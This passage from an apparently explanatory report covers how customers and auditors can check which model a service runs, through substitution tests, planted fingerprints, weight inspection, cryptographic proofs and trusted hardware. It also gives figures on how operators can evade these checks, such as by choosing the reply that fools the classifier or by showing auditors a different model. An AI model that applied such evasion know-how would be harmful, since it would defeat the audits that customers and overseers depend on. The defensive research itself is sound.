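| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
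| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

Detection fell much further for Sonnet than for Sol. To find the cause, Tian had other models rewrite the earlier replies. Paraphrasing them removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute write more like that model. The substitute was therefore copying style and not just subject matter. Training the classifier on switched conversations raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%, but had no effect on detection of MiniMax, which was not in the classifier's training data.

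Examiners can instead ask questions whose answers depend little on style, such as a request for a random digit. This test caught every substitute, but it also flagged honest services, because a long conversation changes the genuine model's answers. Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. When the reference answers came from new conversations, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

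### The Lineup test

In Tian's solution, Lineup, the examiner sends the conversation so far to the official API at each turn, usually four times. A classifier then scores the reseller's reply and the official replies by how much they resemble the genuine model's writing. If the reseller is honest, all the replies come from the same model, and the reseller's is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

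Let $m$ be the number of official replies and $b$ the number that resemble the genuine model less than the reseller's reply does. If there are no ties, the p-value for one turn is

$$u=\frac{b+V}{m+1},$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the values evenly. The test combines $k$ turns by calculating

$$X=-2\sum_{t=1}^{k}\ln u_t.$$

For an honest reseller, $X$ exceeds 15.5 in 5% of four-turn tests. Suppose a substitute's reply comes last in all four turns, so $b$ is 0 each time. If $V$ happens to be 0.5 each time, every $u$ is 0.1 and $X$ is 18.4, so the test flags the reseller. An honest reseller's $u$ values might be 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which give an $X$ of 4.7.

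One turn is not enough to detect a substitute. When a reply is ranked against four official replies, a genuine one comes last one time in five, so a single-turn test with a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most 25% of substitutes.

Tian tested Lineup on Sonnet and Sol, with three substitutes for each. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 honest conversations and correctly flagged 81% of 240 conversations that used a substitute. The 16 official replies for each test cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

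The examiner has to collect the official replies at the same time as the reseller's. When an earlier run collected them two to four days apart, the test wrongly flagged three of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations, which suggests that the official service had changed. A reseller can also make detection harder. In tests on open models, replacing a quarter of the later turns at random lowered the detection rate to about 35% after eight turns. A reseller that knew the classifier, generated eight replies and returned the most convincing one lowered the detection rate from 90% to 78%.

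Lineup shows whether a reseller's replies match those of the official service, but not where the official model came from. If someone had resold Composer 2 honestly, it would have passed the test without revealing anything about Kimi.

### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer that expects others to copy its model can plant secret questions and answers in it in advance. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fine-tune a model to give unusual but sensible answers to ordinary questions. For instance, the model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. The developer can later send these questions to a service it suspects of using a copy, and needs only the text of the replies.

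The method picks each answer at random from $k$ fairly unlikely words. Another model can't know which one the developer picked, so on average it matches at most $1/k$ of the time. If the developer tests $M$ questions and requires more than $m$ matches, where $m$ is above the $M/k$ expected by chance, the false-positive rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

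With three possible words and 100 questions, an unrelated model should give at most about 33 matches on average. The probability of more than 60 matches is below one in a million.

Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of quality. A large supply is useful because each question may work only once. The developer has to reveal the question to prove its case, and other operators can then block it.

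As with any watermark, the owner has to plant the answers before releasing the model. Moonshot could have recognised Composer 2 this way only if it had done so with Kimi K2.5 and the answers had survived Cursor's training. In the experiments, planted answers survived ordinary fine-tuning, but Cursor's training was much heavier. A Cursor executive said that about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the company's own training and a quarter from the Kimi base.

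### Evidence from weights that nobody publishes

An operator can let others check its weights without releasing them, but the available methods establish different things:

| Method | What it can establish | What the examiner must trust | Link to the model customers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Whether the inspected weights are related to a known model's | The operator's choice of files | Only with further tests |
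| Commitment | That the operator has not changed the files since a given date | The cryptography | None by itself |
| Proof of a fingerprint | That the fingerprint came from the committed weights | The cryptography and the fingerprint's accuracy | None by itself |
| Proofs of answers | That sampled answers came from the committed weights | The cryptography, or a chip maker in some versions | Yes, for the service the auditor samples |
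| Secure hardware | Which weights a machine loaded | The chip maker and the software | Yes, for machines whose reports customers check |

### Inspection by an auditor or court expert

The most direct approach is for an independent examiner to run a fingerprint test on the operator's computers. The examiner brings the test program and the public weights of the suspected parent, and leaves with only the result. In software disputes, courts let named experts examine source code on secured computers under a protective order. A judge could set similar terms for weights.

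The test needs little computation, as AWM's short running time showed. MDIR starts from the embedding matrix, which takes up only 0.8 gigabytes if it has 100,000 rows of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each. Agreeing on the terms and securing the room would probably take far more effort than running the test.

The evidence about the inspected files is as strong as it would be for published weights, and includes a p-value if the examiner uses MDIR. But the operator could show the examiner one model and give customers another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one for the audit.

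An examiner can reduce this risk by having ordinary conversations with the public service and comparing its replies with ones generated from the inspected weights, as Lineup does with official replies. The examiner can also use the weights to calculate how probable each public reply would be under the inspected model. This score worked well in Tian's tests on open models, but it also rejected every conversation in which only the service's temperature setting differed. The examiner would therefore need the operator's settings and system prompt as well as the weights. The comparison also cannot show which model the operator uses the following week.

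### Commitments and proofs about weights

A cryptographic commitment stops the operator from later presenting different weights as the original ones. The operator runs the weights and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. It then publishes the code. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the published one. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a model the size of Kimi K2.5 at 16 bits per weight would take about 35 minutes.

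However, the code does not reveal what is in the file. It becomes useful when combined with a zero-knowledge proof, like the one HuRef's developers proposed for their fingerprint. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this idea to a fingerprint based on how a model refuses requests. The proof is short, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

A valid proof shows that the owner calculated the fingerprint correctly, not that the fingerprint is a good test of ancestry. For example, a valid proof of CodeLlama's low HuRef score would still leave CodeLlama's link to Llama 2 unclear. The owner could also commit to an unrelated decoy model and give a valid proof of the decoy's fingerprint. To rule this out, the same commitment has to cover the model that answers customers.

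Proving that an answer came from the committed weights is slow. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per proof with zkLLM for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, but this figure comes from timing the main operations separately and omits some of what a complete proof needs. Checking took less than half a second. If the 131 seconds grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need about three hours. That would be acceptable for a fingerprint, which needs only one proof per version of a model, but not for every answer.

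In Liang and colleagues' method, the operator commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the operator can't train the model on that text afterwards. The operator then proves how well the committed model does on the text. The proof can support a claim about the model's ability or safety, but it is not evidence of ancestry, because two unrelated models may do equally well.

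*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many computers can share the work. Each layer's proof takes up about 7 kilobytes, but that figure covers models with a hidden width of up to 768, compared with 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

### Checking a sample of the answers

The operator can avoid most of the work by proving only part of each calculation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the operator commits to every intermediate value used to compute an answer. The examiner then traces a random path from a random output value back through the layers to the input, checking that each value along the way follows from the committed weights. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it reveals some information about the model, and the security argument covers only substitute models that behave very differently from the committed one.

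Another way to save work is to check only a few answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer. The operator must already have committed to the weights and to the scores it used to choose tokens. The proof shows how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would produce at full precision. Rounding normally causes small differences, but a different model produces many large ones.

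If the operator cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and each check catches a false answer with probability $d$, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the operator is

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}.$$

When Guo and colleagues replaced Llama-3-70B with the 8-billion-parameter version, they caught at least 42% of the false answers in each of three sets of questions. An operator that made this substitution for 10% of its requests would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 70 checks. Quantised copies are harder to detect. The lowest detection rate for them was 1.3%, which would raise the number of checks needed to about 2,300.

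Recording the scores slowed the service by at most about 1%. Each check took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so an answer that took ten seconds would take about 1 to 2.5 hours to check. This is practical for a few thousand checks among millions of requests. However, the prototype ran the calculations in a protected area of an Intel processor instead of producing purely mathematical proofs, so the examiner would also have to trust Intel.

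Guo and colleagues assume that the operator cheats to save money and won't pay extra to avoid detection. A company that wants to hide where its model came from has a different motive and might pay. The method also shows only that the answers are consistent with the committed weights. Someone would still have to inspect those weights, or obtain a proof of their fingerprint under the same commitment, to learn where they came from.

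### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. A customer's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this process, which is called attestation.

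If an auditor examines a set of weights and publishes their hash, attestation lets customers check that the machine answering them has loaded the same file. The operator could also run a fingerprint test inside the protected area, so that the chip signs the result and no auditor has to see the weights. However, customers have to check each connection, because the operator could use attested machines for some requests and ordinary ones for the rest.

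Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows Llama-3-8B on one H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, the number of tokens per second fell by 15%. Kimi K2.5 would need at least 13 such chips even at one byte per weight, and Cai and colleagues did not measure the slowdown for a protected model spread across several chips.

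Customers no longer have to trust the operator, but they do have to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area. Cai and colleagues say this software should be open source, since a customer can learn very little from the hash of an unknown program. Guo and colleagues point out that companies using other hardware, such as Google's AI chips, might have to redesign their systems at great expense.

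### Secrecy, security and rights of access

Developers have good reasons not to hand over their weights. A competitor with a copy could use the model without paying for its training, and the weights may contain private information from the training data. Weights stolen during an inspection could also be dangerous, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can do this to a powerful Chinese model with public weights for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

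These are strong arguments against giving outsiders a copy, but weaker ones against letting them run a test. A p-value takes a few bytes, while the weights of the largest models take a terabyte or more, so an operator can let the result out of a secured room and keep the weights in. Some risk remains, because every additional person with access could make a mistake or act dishonestly. Proofs and secure hardware reduce that risk but cost more.

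The case for access is strongest when a model's origin affects other people, such as customers exposed to an inherited flaw or a developer trying to enforce a licence. Disclosing the origin would often be enough, as it was for Composer 2. Inspection matters most when the operator denies that the model is derived from another or has a reason to lie about it.

The law gives outsiders little help. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and neither requirement lets a customer or competitor examine a model's weights.

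Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but the Commission could argue that the wording covers them. Only the Commission has this power, so a customer or rival developer would still need a contract, a court order or the operator's consent.
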